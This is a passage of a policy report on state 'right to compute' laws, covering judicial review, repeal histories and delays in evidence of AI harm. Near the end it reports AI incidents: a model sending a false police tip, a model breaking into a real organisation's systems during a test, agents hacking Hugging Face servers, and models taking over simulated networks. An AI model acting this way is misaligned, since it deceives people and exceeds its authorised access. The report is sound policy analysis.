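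The court also refused to weigh the crime statistics that both sides offered. Violent crime had risen in one year and fallen in the next, and the judges thought such changing evidence "ill-suited to constitutional analysis". They cited legal scholar Adam Winkler's study of federal cases, which found that laws survived strict scrutiny 30 percent of the time over 13 years.

Judges might be less lenient toward AI rules than they were toward the gun laws in these cases, because the courts had support that an AI regulator would lack. The U.S. Supreme Court had already written that its gun rulings did not cast doubt on "longstanding prohibitions" on possession by felons. Nobody can point to a long history of testing AI models before release, or to a substantial consensus about who should need a licence to train one.

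Montana's wording would also make it harder for a judge to follow *Merritt*. The act requires a restriction to be "demonstrably necessary", so common sense may not be enough. Under its definition, whether an interest is compelling depends partly on whether less restrictive means would work. Regulators would have to rely on recent test results, which change as new models come out. A judge who distrusted yearly crime figures might distrust those results even more.

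### Environmental rights with delayed effects

Pennsylvania adopted its Environmental Rights Amendment in 1971. *The potential meanings of a constitutional public trust* (2020) explains that the amendment creates a right to clean air, pure water and the preservation of certain environmental values. It also makes the public the beneficiary of a trust, under which the state must conserve natural resources for present and future generations.

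For four decades the amendment had little effect in court. Judges largely treated it as a statement of policy that might need further legislation before anyone could enforce it. *Recognition of Environmental Rights for Pennsylvania Citizens* (Dernbach and Prokopchak, 2017) traces the loss of the amendment's original meaning to two early cases, one about a tower overlooking the Gettysburg battlefield and the other *Payne v. Kassab*. It follows the "unhappy legacy" of *Payne* through later court cases and state agency decisions.

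In December 2013 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down parts of Act 13, a recent law on drilling for shale gas, in *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth*. The act had restricted local regulation of drilling and required towns to allow industrial uses in every zoning district, according to the law firm Hangley Aronchick (2016). Like the laws that now stop cities from restricting data centres, it protected an industry by taking power away from local governments. The court restored that power partly on the basis of a state constitutional right that legislators had been able to ignore for forty years.

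Even then, the meaning of the right was unsettled. Four of the seven justices voted to strike down the provisions, but only three relied on the environmental amendment, as the advocacy group PennFuture explains. The fourth relied on a different constitutional principle, so the three justices' reading did not bind later courts. Meyer's *The People Have A Right* describes a series of later decisions in which the court strengthened the amendment.

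Montana's right to a "clean and healthful environment" dates from its 1972 constitution, and the state's courts had enforced it before. In December 2024, the state's supreme court extended it to climate change in *Held v. State* (Montana Supreme Court, 2024). Young people had challenged a law that limited how state environmental reviews could consider greenhouse gas emissions. The state argued that the constitution's framers had not meant the right to cover harm from climate change. The court rejected this argument, citing earlier cases that had called the right "forward-looking and preventative" (as quoted by the Network for Public Health Law). *Montana Supreme Court affirms decision in Held, historic youth climate case* (Drew and Miller, 2024) reports that two statutes were struck down as a result.

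The *Held* court applied strict scrutiny more rigorously than the courts in the gun cases did. It required the state to have a compelling interest and to take "the least onerous path" to its objective (Green Amendments For The Generations, *Held v. State of Montana, MT Supreme Court ruling*, 2024). Missouri's judges had said the legislature need not try every milder alternative. If Montana's judges applied the *Held* test to computing, a developer could defeat a licensing law by showing that mandatory testing would work as well.

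*Held* also suggests that Montana's judges might extend a constitutional right to compute to technology that voters never imagined. The analogy is imperfect, because courts used the environmental rights in *Held* and *Robinson Township* to strike down laws that weakened safeguards, while developers would use a right to compute against laws that added them. The two Montana rights could also conflict. People living near a proposed data centre could rely on the environmental right, which outranks a statute such as the Right to Compute Act. If the right to compute were also constitutional, judges would have to reconcile the two.

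A change in federal law can also activate a state provision that has had no legal effect. While *Roe v. Wade* protected abortion rights nationally, four states adopted anti-abortion amendments they could not enforce. Bannon notes that these took effect once the Supreme Court overruled *Roe*. If Congress blocked state AI rules for three years, a state's right to compute might likewise make no difference until the ban expired. Legislators who had waited to regulate would then have to work within that right.

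### How often courts strike down state laws

The cases so far are well known, and a right that produces famous cases may not be typical. In *The Role of Constitutional Features in Judicial Review*, Brown (2018) counted how often supreme courts in 49 states struck down state actions under their own constitutions from 1995 to 1998. They did so an average of 4.5 times per state over the four years, with totals ranging from 0 to 16. When someone claimed that a state action violated the state constitution, the court struck it down 21 percent of the time.

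Brown then estimated how the number of invalidations would change if one feature of a constitution changed and the others stayed at their median values.

| Feature of the constitution | Change | Estimated laws and other actions struck down in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Length | From 14,630 to 31,550 words | Rises from 0.9 to 6.3 |
| Amendments adopted over four years | From 2 to 8 | Falls from 6.8 to 0.7 |
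| Age | From 37 to 129 years | Falls from 6.5 to 3.5 |

Brown argues that a long constitution settles many policy questions in advance and leaves legislators less room. Frequent amendment keeps the text in line with what legislators want. New constitutions contain drafting errors and fragile compromises, and judges have few precedents for interpreting them.

The finding on length is the more secure of the two main results. It appears even in a simple regression, while the effect of amendments appears only after Brown uses a statistical method to separate cause from effect, since court rulings can also provoke amendments. The method predicts how often a state amends its constitution from features such as the size of the legislature, and Brown acknowledges that these may be weak predictors. Other versions of the analysis gave similar results, but all of them use data from 49 states in the 1990s.

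The breadth of a right to compute might matter more than its length, since it would add only a few sentences to a constitution but remove many future policy choices from ordinary legislation. Brown's result on amendments suggests that a broad right would do less damage in states that amend their constitutions often, because legislators and voters there have more chances to correct a clause that judges have read too broadly.

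### Old laws, new laws and missing bills

The age of the challenged law seems to matter a great deal. In the leading farming and gun cases, judges upheld every law that was older than the constitutional right, but their rulings on newer laws were mixed.

| Right | What people challenged | Older than the right? | Result | Time from adoption to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, Missouri | Ban on growing marijuana | Yes | Upheld | 3 years |
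| Farming, Missouri | Disease rules for captive deer | No, but the state had long regulated the industry | Upheld | 4 years |
| Arms, Louisiana | Ban on gun possession by felons | Yes | Upheld | Under 2 years |
| Arms, Missouri | Ban on gun possession by nonviolent felons | Yes | Upheld | 18 months |
| Environment, Pennsylvania | Limits on local control of gas drilling | No | Struck down | 42 years |
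| Environment, Montana | Limits on considering greenhouse gases | No | Struck down | 52 years |

Six prominent rulings are too few to give a reliable rate, but the judges' reasoning supports the pattern. They repeatedly assumed that voters had not meant to invalidate familiar laws. Most states have few AI laws, so a right to compute adopted now would predate most of the rules it might block, and the state could rarely argue that voters had meant to keep those rules.

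Winkler's finding that 30 percent of laws survive strict scrutiny is a better starting point for a rough estimate of a new AI rule's chances than Brown's finding that about four in five constitutional claims fail. Brown's figure includes claims that courts judged by more lenient tests. A narrow duty to report serious incidents probably has a better than 30 percent chance of surviving, and a licence requirement based on the amount of computation probably has a lower chance. These estimates depend heavily on the judges and the wording. Louisiana's gun amendment, for instance, has left most gun laws in place despite its absolute-sounding promise that the right "shall not be infringed", a phrase that New Hampshire's failed CACR 6 also used.

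Court records also leave out every proposal that legislators dropped because they expected to lose in court. Suppose legislators consider 20 restrictions on AI. Their lawyers warn that courts would probably strike down 12, so nobody introduces them. The legislature passes the other eight, and a court strikes down two. The right has then stopped 14 of the 20 restrictions, but someone who read only the cases might conclude that it blocks just a quarter, because six of the eight laws survived.

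The bias can also go in the other direction. Many of the gun challenges came from people facing years in prison, who had good reason to try even a weak constitutional argument. Their defeats raise the share of laws that survive but don't show that a stronger challenge to a different law would fail. Some of the 12 missing AI bills might have died in committee anyway, or been bad ideas.

Researchers could look for bills that a right to compute may have deterred by comparing similar states before and after one of them adopted the right, counting bills introduced as well as bills passed. They could also examine advice from legislative lawyers and interview officials. Vanderby's interview with the chair of the Yellowstone County commissioners is an early example, since the commissioners' hesitation would not appear in any court case.

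## How often and how fast such laws are repealed

Lawmakers can repeal a right to compute, or write an exception into it, if judges use it to strike down an AI rule or if uncertainty about the right keeps officials from proposing one. Montana's legislature has not held a regular session since it passed the Right to Compute Act, so nobody knows from experience how long the act will last. The available evidence comes from older laws, mostly on other subjects.

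### Close referendums since 1900

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford University, followed more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. According to the abstract of his 2023 paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, passing a referendum makes a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later.

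Popular policies are more likely to pass and more likely to last, so comparing all the measures that passed with all those that failed would mix up the effect of passing with the effect of popularity. To get this figure, Freitas-Groff separated the two effects with a method called regression discontinuity. He took measures that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, usually 50 percent, and traced each policy through the later history of the state's laws. A measure that wins 50.4 percent of the vote has about as much support as one that wins 49.6 percent, and rain on election day could have reversed either result. If measures that barely passed are much more likely to be law decades later, passing is probably the reason.

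After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed on a later attempt, mostly in the first few years or decades, after which the gap between the two groups stopped closing.

Supporters of a defeated measure often try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to local votes on land conservation. On average, places where a measure barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums, and passed about 0.28 more, than places where one barely passed.

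Close referendums are an imperfect guide to Montana's act, which passed the state Senate 50–0. A simulation in a later version of Freitas-Groff's paper estimates that for citizen initiatives with more than 55 percent support, the effect of passing is about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because many of them would have become law eventually anyway. That would still leave an effect of about 30 percentage points. He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of state laws, acts of Congress and foreign referendums, although proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. In states where a referendum needs a supermajority, repeal looked slightly rarer, but there were too few cases to be sure.

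These figures probably overstate how long a right to compute would block a particular AI rule. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if some version of it was. If Montana kept its act but exempted safety tests for large models, the act would still count as in force, even though regulators had got the exemption they needed. The figures also include many policies that nobody had a good reason to repeal. Their survival, even for 40 years, is poor evidence of how long people would take to change a law that was causing trouble.

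### Fading attention and organised support

Freitas-Groff thinks these policies persist because people stop paying attention. A policy tends to reach the ballot when interest in its subject is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and few people care enough to reopen the question. Stanford's social science institute, IRISS, describes a game-theoretic model he used to show how changing political interest can keep a policy in place. He found no evidence that voters come to support policies they had opposed, or that policies create their own support.

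If fading attention is the cause, policies that people keep watching should be easier to reverse. Freitas-Groff found that measures were modestly less persistent if they directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the election season. The size of a policy's likely impact, whether judged subjectively or by its projected effect on the budget, made no difference.

Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* puts more weight on organised supporters. He and a fellow political scientist, Nate Birkhead, classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into five types, and found that repeals were the least likely to become law. Ragusa gives three reasons. The sponsors of a new law can add provisions to win votes, but a repeal offers legislators little to bargain over. The people and companies that benefit from a law fight to keep it. And the party that passed it doesn't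 want to give its rivals a victory, even if the law has turned out badly.

A law is most likely to be repealed in its first ten years, after which the chance drops sharply. Ragusa found that repeals succeed mainly when a party with few internal divisions takes control of Congress after a long time out of power. For example, Congress imposed a national speed limit on the states in 1974, and Republicans repealed it in 1995 after winning both chambers for the first time in decades. Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that legislators repeal laws to fix problems. If they are right, proof that an AI system had caused harm might not be enough to make Congress lift a ban on state AI laws. The timing could depend more on which party had passed the ban and when its opponents next won a large enough majority.

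On Freitas-Groff's account, AI laws should be easier to reverse than most because AI is constantly in the news. But voters can follow AI for years without hearing of a right-to-compute act. Residents of Yellowstone County had a reason to learn about Montana's only when a company proposed a huge data centre there and the act seemed to limit how they could respond. A serious accident could also draw attention to such an act if it was visibly blocking the response. On Ragusa's account, delay makes repeal harder because each new data centre gives another company a reason to defend the law.

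The two explanations could each be right about different laws. Freitas-Groff's finding that policies don't build their own support is an average over hundreds of policies, so a minority of them still could. A law meant to attract an industry may well be in that minority. Data centre owners would also keep following the issue after most voters had stopped, which would make repeal harder than either explanation implies by itself.

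### State constitutions change often, but most clauses stay

State constitutions look far less permanent than Freitas-Groff's results would suggest. In *American Constitutional Exceptionalism Revisited*, Versteeg and Zackin divided the number of years in which each state amended or replaced its constitution by the number of years the state has existed. The average is 0.35, or about one year in three, compared with 0.07 for the U.S. Constitution. Louisiana has the highest rate of any state, at 0.68, and Vermont and New Hampshire have the lowest.

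Versteeg and Zackin argue that this flexibility is deliberate. Drafters who distrusted officials, including judges, gave them detailed instructions and expected voters to keep the instructions up to date. *Constitutions Unentrenched* (2016) concludes that most democratic constitutions change too often to entrench their contents well. A constitutional right to compute might therefore seem fairly easy to remove.

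A state can amend its constitution often and still leave most of its sections unchanged. Suppose a constitution has 200 sections and voters adopt 1.3 amendments a year, the average that Dinan counted. They would adopt 39 in 30 years. If each one altered a single section chosen at random, about 82 percent of the original sections would still be untouched. The share could be higher in practice, because many amendments add sections instead of altering old ones. Versteeg and Zackin warn that their rate doesn't show how much changed. Their measure counts 1966, when California adopted 130 amendments, the same as a year with a single trivial amendment.

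In *Sticky Legacies*, Miller, Aroca and colleagues (2016) collected the constitutions of 32 states from 1776 to 1907. For six of those states, they used software to match each section of the first constitution with its closest equivalent in 1907 and count how many words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other.

Minnesota's constitution still had 96 percent of its 1857 sections 50 years later. Alabama adopted six constitutions between 1819 and 1901. Of the 117 sections in the first, 62 were gone by 1907, 41 survived in altered form, and 14 survived intact, so nearly half outlasted five replacements of the whole document. Miller and colleagues conclude that a section is likely to stay once it is included, though states often reword it. They couldn't tell whether the rewording changed what a section did. Their data end in 1907, before most states had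 let citizens propose amendments by petition.

A right to compute is also broader than the detailed clauses that Versteeg and Zackin discuss. If a constitution caps a fee at $50, everyone can see when inflation has made the cap too low. With a broad right, judges supply much of its meaning, so legislators may not know what they need to amend until a court has ruled against them.

Some amendment rules affect the odds more than others. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (Blake, Cozza and colleagues, 2023) examines amendments that state legislatures proposed between 1987 and 2009. States that required a larger legislative majority did not propose noticeably fewer amendments, but the rules for the popular vote did affect how many amendments voters ratified. This suggests that New Hampshire's requirement of two-thirds of voters may be a bigger obstacle than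 Montana's requirement of two-thirds of legislators.

Blake and colleagues also found that states proposed and ratified more amendments when their social capital rose, which they measured by group membership, civic activity and volunteering. The effect was statistically reliable in 32 of the 47 states they analysed. Existing groups can recruit supporters and explain a proposal to voters, which makes a campaign cheaper. By this reasoning, a state with active neighbourhood associations and county federations might remove a harmful clause sooner than one with identical voting rules but fewer such groups. But the study counted amendments of every kind, and most were unrelated to removing a right.

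### Arkansas protects crypto mines, then changes its mind

The closest precedent for repealing a right to compute comes from Arkansas. In April 2023, its legislature passed Act 851 almost unanimously to protect cryptocurrency mines, large collections of computers that earn digital currency by solving equations. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2023), the act barred local governments from imposing requirements on mines that they did not impose on other data centres, and from rezoning land in a way that discriminated against mining. Like Montana's act, it shielded computing from local regulation and left the legislature free to change the law later.

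The computers need powerful cooling fans, which can run day and night. One resident of Faulkner County told a public meeting that she could hear a mine from inside her home, four miles away. In May, the Association of Arkansas Counties realised how much the act would limit its members' powers. It sent them a model noise ordinance in June, and at least a dozen counties passed ordinances before the act took effect on 1 August. Lawyers for several mining companies warned that the ordinances would be unenforceable if they conflicted with state law.

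Faulkner County removed the parts of its ordinance that singled out crypto mines, along with requirements for permits and noise studies. Some members of the county's governing body thought a rule should address noise in general. Maree Coats, who sponsored the ordinance, feared that such large changes would make it harder to defend in court.

Rick McClure, the Republican state representative who wrote the act, said that nobody had spoken against it in committee or on the floor. He also admitted that large mines "can be loud and annoying". The legislature passed the act before most of its eventual opponents knew it existed.

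In May 2024, 13 months after passing the act, Arkansas restored local governments' power to regulate mines. Residents and county officials had pressed for the change, and Joshua Bryant, a senator who had sponsored the original act with McClure, helped lead the effort. Fears about Chinese ownership of some mines added support. In even-numbered years, the Arkansas legislature meets only to pass a budget, unless two-thirds of each chamber agree to take up another subject. If either chamber had fallen short of two-thirds, the counties would have had to wait for the regular session in 2025.

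Existing mines could keep running after the reversal if they complied with new noise controls and other requirements, but the legislature also barred owners controlled from certain foreign countries, including China.

Arkansas shows how quickly a legislature can drop this kind of law when conditions are favourable. The harm began at once, anyone nearby could hear it, its source was clear, and the mines had few local defenders. Arkansas is a poor guide to how quickly a legislature would act if the harm were a gradual loss of jobs, or a security flaw that only specialists could demonstrate.

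### Oregon puts a price on land-use rules

In November 2004, 61 percent of Oregon voters approved Measure 37. Under this statute, if a land-use rule was adopted after a family acquired its land and had lowered the land's value, the government had to pay for the loss or exempt the owner. Local governments had almost no money for such payments, so they nearly always granted the exemption. They could still pass new land-use rules, but they couldn't afford to apply them to many of the people the rules were meant for.

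A property-rights group, Oregonians in Action, had campaigned on the story of Dorothy English, a woman in her nineties who wanted to divide her land for her family. By December 2006 owners had filed about 7,000 claims, covering more than 700,000 acres. Some came from timber companies and from developers who wanted to build subdivisions on farmland. Voters who had sympathised with English could now see on a map what was planned near their own homes.

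Opponents had first challenged Measure 37 in court. A trial judge struck it down in October 2005, but the Oregon Supreme Court reinstated it four months later. The court rejected the argument that the measure unlawfully limited the legislature's power, because legislators could still amend or repeal it.

Farmers, conservation groups and Governor Ted Kulongoski then pressed for a change in the law. Democrats won control of the state House in 2006, and the next year the legislature sent voters a replacement, Measure 49. It passed with 62 percent of the vote in November 2007, three years after Measure 37.

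Measure 49 gave existing claimants part of what they were due under Measure 37. Most could build up to three houses, and some could build as many as ten if they proved a large enough loss. They could no longer use their claims to build shops, factories or large subdivisions, unless they had already done enough work to gain a legal right to finish. Governments still owe compensation when a new rule limits housing, farming or forestry and lowers the value of land. Oregon therefore kept a narrower obstacle to land-use regulation, so Measure 37 would probably count as having survived under Freitas-Groff's method.

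### National Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, is the best-known constitutional provision that Americans have repealed. It entrenched a restriction rather than a permission, so it is useful here only as evidence of how long it takes to repeal an amendment people regret. The states ratified it in January 1919, and it took effect a year later.

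Public evidence against Prohibition accumulated throughout the 1920s as newspapers covered gang violence and bribery. In January 1931 a federal commission led by George Wickersham, a former attorney general, documented widespread violations of the law but, as a body, still opposed repeal. The Depression gave Prohibition's opponents another argument, because a legal drinks trade would pay taxes and employ people.

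Wealthy industrialists funded the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment. Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican, founded a women's organisation for repeal in 1929, and it soon claimed more than a million members. Their work fits the finding by Blake and colleagues that organised groups make amendments easier to pass. The Democrats endorsed repeal in 1932 and won that year's election by a landslide.

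Congress proposed the Twenty-first Amendment, which repealed Prohibition, in February 1933, and enough states had ratified it by 5 December. Congress loosened the restriction before then. In March it legalised weak beer by changing the statutory definition of an intoxicating drink, and Americans could buy it from April. A state legislature bound by a constitutional right to compute might also be able to act before repeal, for example by regulating a use of AI that the right doesn't clearly cover.

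The amendment that repealed Prohibition let states keep their own bans on alcohol, and Mississippi kept its ban until 1966. Repeal also ended pending prosecutions under the federal Prohibition law, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in 1934.

### Measuring from the evidence

A law's harm may become clear only long after it passes, so this table also counts the months from evidence of harm to repeal. Those evidence dates are judgements made with hindsight. Supporters of Prohibition, in particular, would have disputed that the case against it was clear by January 1931.

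| Law | From passage to reversal | When the harm was plain | From evidence to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Act 851 | 13 months | May 2023, when counties began to respond | 12 months |
| Oregon Measure 37 | 36 months | December 2006, when most claims were in | 11 months |
| Eighteenth Amendment | 179 months | January 1931, when the Wickersham commission reported | 35 months |

Prohibition lasted almost fourteen times as long as the Arkansas act, but once the harm was plain, its reversal took only about three times as long. In all three cases, people changed the law within three years of that point. This is encouraging, but the cases include only laws that people managed to reverse. They leave out campaigns that failed and harmful laws that nobody organised against.

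The table also includes time that lawmakers would have needed anyway. Arkansas counties took about two months to go from a model ordinance to enforceable rules. A county that wanted to regulate mines after 1 August 2023 faced a reversal delay of about nine months.

Reversals also took effect later for some people than for others. Arkansas let existing mines continue, and Oregon let claimants build some of their houses. If a state repealed a right to compute on similar terms, it might restrict new AI models at once but exempt those already released, either for a time or permanently.

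### Rough delays for a statute and an amendment

These estimates apply to a state like Montana or New Hampshire where someone has produced convincing evidence of harm and wants to restrict an AI system. They assume the restriction would fail the test in the state's right-to-compute law, so someone would have to change that law first.

| Form of the right | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 0 years | 1.5 years | 10 years |
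| Constitutional amendment | 1 year | 5.5 years | 20 years |

For a statute, the low figure is zero because a legislature that would have written the AI rule itself can override the right in the same bill. The middle figure is for a county or agency that has to wait for the legislature, and comes from the 19 months in the earlier Montana example. Arkansas was faster, but only because two-thirds of its legislators agreed to take up the subject in a budget session. The high figure assumes that supporters of the statute block every attempt to change it for a decade. Beyond ten years, if state legislatures behave like the Congresses that Ragusa studied, repeal becomes unlikely and the estimate is no longer very useful.

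In New Hampshire, the wait for an amendment can be as short as about ten months, from a bill's passage early in an even-numbered year to the vote that November. A prompt citizen petition in Montana could be faster.

The middle figure is for a case in which Montana's legislators need two sessions to find the 100 votes for a proposal and voters then reject it once. If the evidence appeared in June 2027, the 2029 session would end without a proposal, and voters would reject one in 2032 before approving it in 2034. The restriction would start in November 2034 instead of April 2029, a delay of 67 months. Every further failure, in the legislature or at the polls, would add two years.

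The high figure is 20 years, but a law could last longer. Freitas-Groff reports that passing a measure still makes a difference of more than 40 points after several periods, the shortest of which is 20 years. Missouri's stem cell amendment, the closest analogue to a constitutional right to compute, has already lasted 20 years, although nobody has yet produced the kind of evidence that would test it.

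The evidence for all six numbers is weak. The three histories are hand-picked, and only one involves computers. Ragusa's ten-year window comes from Congress, and Freitas-Groff's policies cover every subject that reached a close vote. Few laws that protect a technology are old enough to show how they end. The middle figures also depend on guesses about how many attempts would fail. If Montana's legislators found 100 votes in their first session and voters approved the amendment the next year, the delay would fall from 5.5 years to about 1.5.

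## When evidence of AI harm arrives

The repeal estimates start from the day someone has convincing evidence of harm. That day may come months or decades after the harm begins, and an entrenching law can postpone it further by raising the amount of evidence lawmakers need.

### Five steps from capability to proof

Evidence about a dangerous AI system usually has to go through five steps. First, a model gains a new capability or develops a fault. Someone detects it and then discloses it to people outside the company or laboratory. Experts come to agree on what it means. Finally, a legislature or court accepts it as proof.

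Evidence can stall at any of these steps. A fault may go unnoticed because nobody has tested for it. A company may find the fault and not disclose it, or experts may dispute whether a laboratory result applies outside the laboratory. The evidence may also arrive just after the legislative session ends.

A legislature with its ordinary powers can act while experts still disagree, because rational basis review requires only a conceivable justification. Under a law like Montana's, which requires a restriction to be "demonstrably necessary", a cautious legislature would wait for the experts to agree. An entrenching law can therefore cause two delays. Lawmakers first wait for stronger evidence, and if a court would still find that evidence insufficient, they then have to change the law. The repeal estimates cover only the second delay.

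### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change its course cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy and daily life have adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

For example, in 1900 a city could have kept cars out of its centre with almost no disruption, but nobody could have shown the council how many people they would kill. A century later there was extensive evidence of the deaths, but people in whole suburbs had no other way to get to work.

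Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. A law that locks in a permission while AI is changing quickly goes against his advice, and so does a strict licensing system that nobody can later dismantle. The dilemma supports keeping both permissions and restrictions easy to reverse, but it doesn't settle which to start with.

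### Eight months of cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to take over the institute's simulated company network from start to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the same job would take a person 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended, and the institute wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

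The April figures were out of date by the middle of May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of the same model took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete.

To test models against stronger defences, the AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated network called Zero Energy, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike the earlier network, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find. The institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed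 every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results only 18 days later. But OpenAI had already launched the model, with its safeguards on, about two weeks before the results came out. Most of the delay came from the five months it took to build a test hard enough to answer the question the institute had left open in April.

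A test that every model fails gives little warning before one passes it. If only complete break-ins counted, Zero Energy would have shown no danger with GPT-5.6 Sol and then complete success with GPT-6 Astra. A large set of graded challenges shows change more gradually. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the same two models solved 34 (15 percent) and 86 (38 percent) of the 226 problems in one such set. A legislature that wanted early warning would do better to follow results like these than to wait for a model to break completely into a simulated network.

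Experts now broadly agree on how capable these models are. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model at that level can, for instance, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The institute's results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that level.

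The danger to an ordinary company is less clear. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute switched the safeguards off, had no security team watching the network, and gave the model a head start through a setup error. A developer challenging a state restriction would raise all three points. The state could reply that many small firms have no security team either, and that it shouldn't have to rely on safeguards that the developer can change. A judge could reasonably accept either argument.

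The day after the results, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The centre did not need to settle that argument first, because an agency can give advice on evidence that might not justify a binding rule.

The December results also happen to arrive in time for the Montana legislature's regular session, which opens in January 2027. If the institute had published six months later, it would have missed that session, and the state might have had to wait two more years to act on the results.

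### Incidents that nobody noticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene. The model's instructions prohibited logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

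The tip did no known damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that when Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. By then the police had held the evidence for 81 days without knowing what it was.

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly all of the delay was in detection, as Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to notify the police. The federal drafts that would give companies 15 days to report a serious incident would not have helped, even if they covered something this minor, because Anthropic reported the tip within 15 days of discovering it.

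A more serious incident in January 2026 took longer to find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic published it |
|---|---|---|---|
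| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 9 October |
| Break-in during a test | January 2026 | August | 9 September |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the January break-in took so long to surface. The company had first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. That search missed a set of records it should have included, which staff found only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no further case as serious.

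The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* (2026) reports that Anthropic began its July review after OpenAI disclosed that two of OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might not have looked then, and the public might have learned of Anthropic's incidents much later.

These cases are good evidence that companies can miss what their own models do, even when they keep the records, but weaker evidence of serious harm. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the false tip and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact", and it treated the break-ins as significantly more severe. But a state deciding whether to regulate would have depended on the company for nearly all of this information. In September,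 the heads of leading AI companies signed an agreement to police themselves. President Trump called it "morally binding", ABC News reported, but a court cannot enforce a moral commitment.

### Reassuring results go out of date

Evidence can also lag when it suggests that AI is safe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. About half could use leading AI models, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks chosen to represent skills that someone could misuse.

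Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

This is a good argument for waiting before regulating. AI models had already outscored experts on written biology tests, and policymakers were worried. If a legislature had acted on those scores alone in mid-2025, it would have been guarding against a danger that the trial then did not find when people did the hands-on work.

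The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped, however. So few people finished that the results are compatible with AI making completion about a quarter as likely or more than two and a half times as likely. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers concluded that the models brought a modest benefit without substantially raising the number of novices who completed the work.

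The results were also nearly six months old when the paper came out. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. By December 2026 the models in the trial were more than 15 months old. In the cyber tests, an older model failed completely where a newer one, a single step later, succeeded completely. Laboratory work may change more slowly, because a model can't give a novice manual skill, but a trial of old models can't establish that.

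Suppose Montana required developers to test new models for dangerous biological help, and a company challenged the rule in 2027. The company could cite a careful randomised trial that found no significant effect. The state might have only models' scores on written tests and an argument that models had improved since the trial. It could commission a new trial, but the first one took nearly eight months from its opening session to publication, not counting planning and recruitment. By the time a new trial was published, developers would probably have released newer models, and the company could call that trial out of date too.

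### A century of warnings about asbestos

In the well-documented case of asbestos, the early steps went quickly, but the later ones took most of a century. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that a microscope examination had revealed the "sharp glass-like jagged nature" of asbestos dust, and that workers had already suffered injury where the dust hung in the air. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reprints her report.

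In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry that factories were reportedly taking more care over dust, so the disease was now less likely. Slides from CCCEP (2015), a British climate policy research centre, describe this assertion as "authoritative but unsubstantiated".

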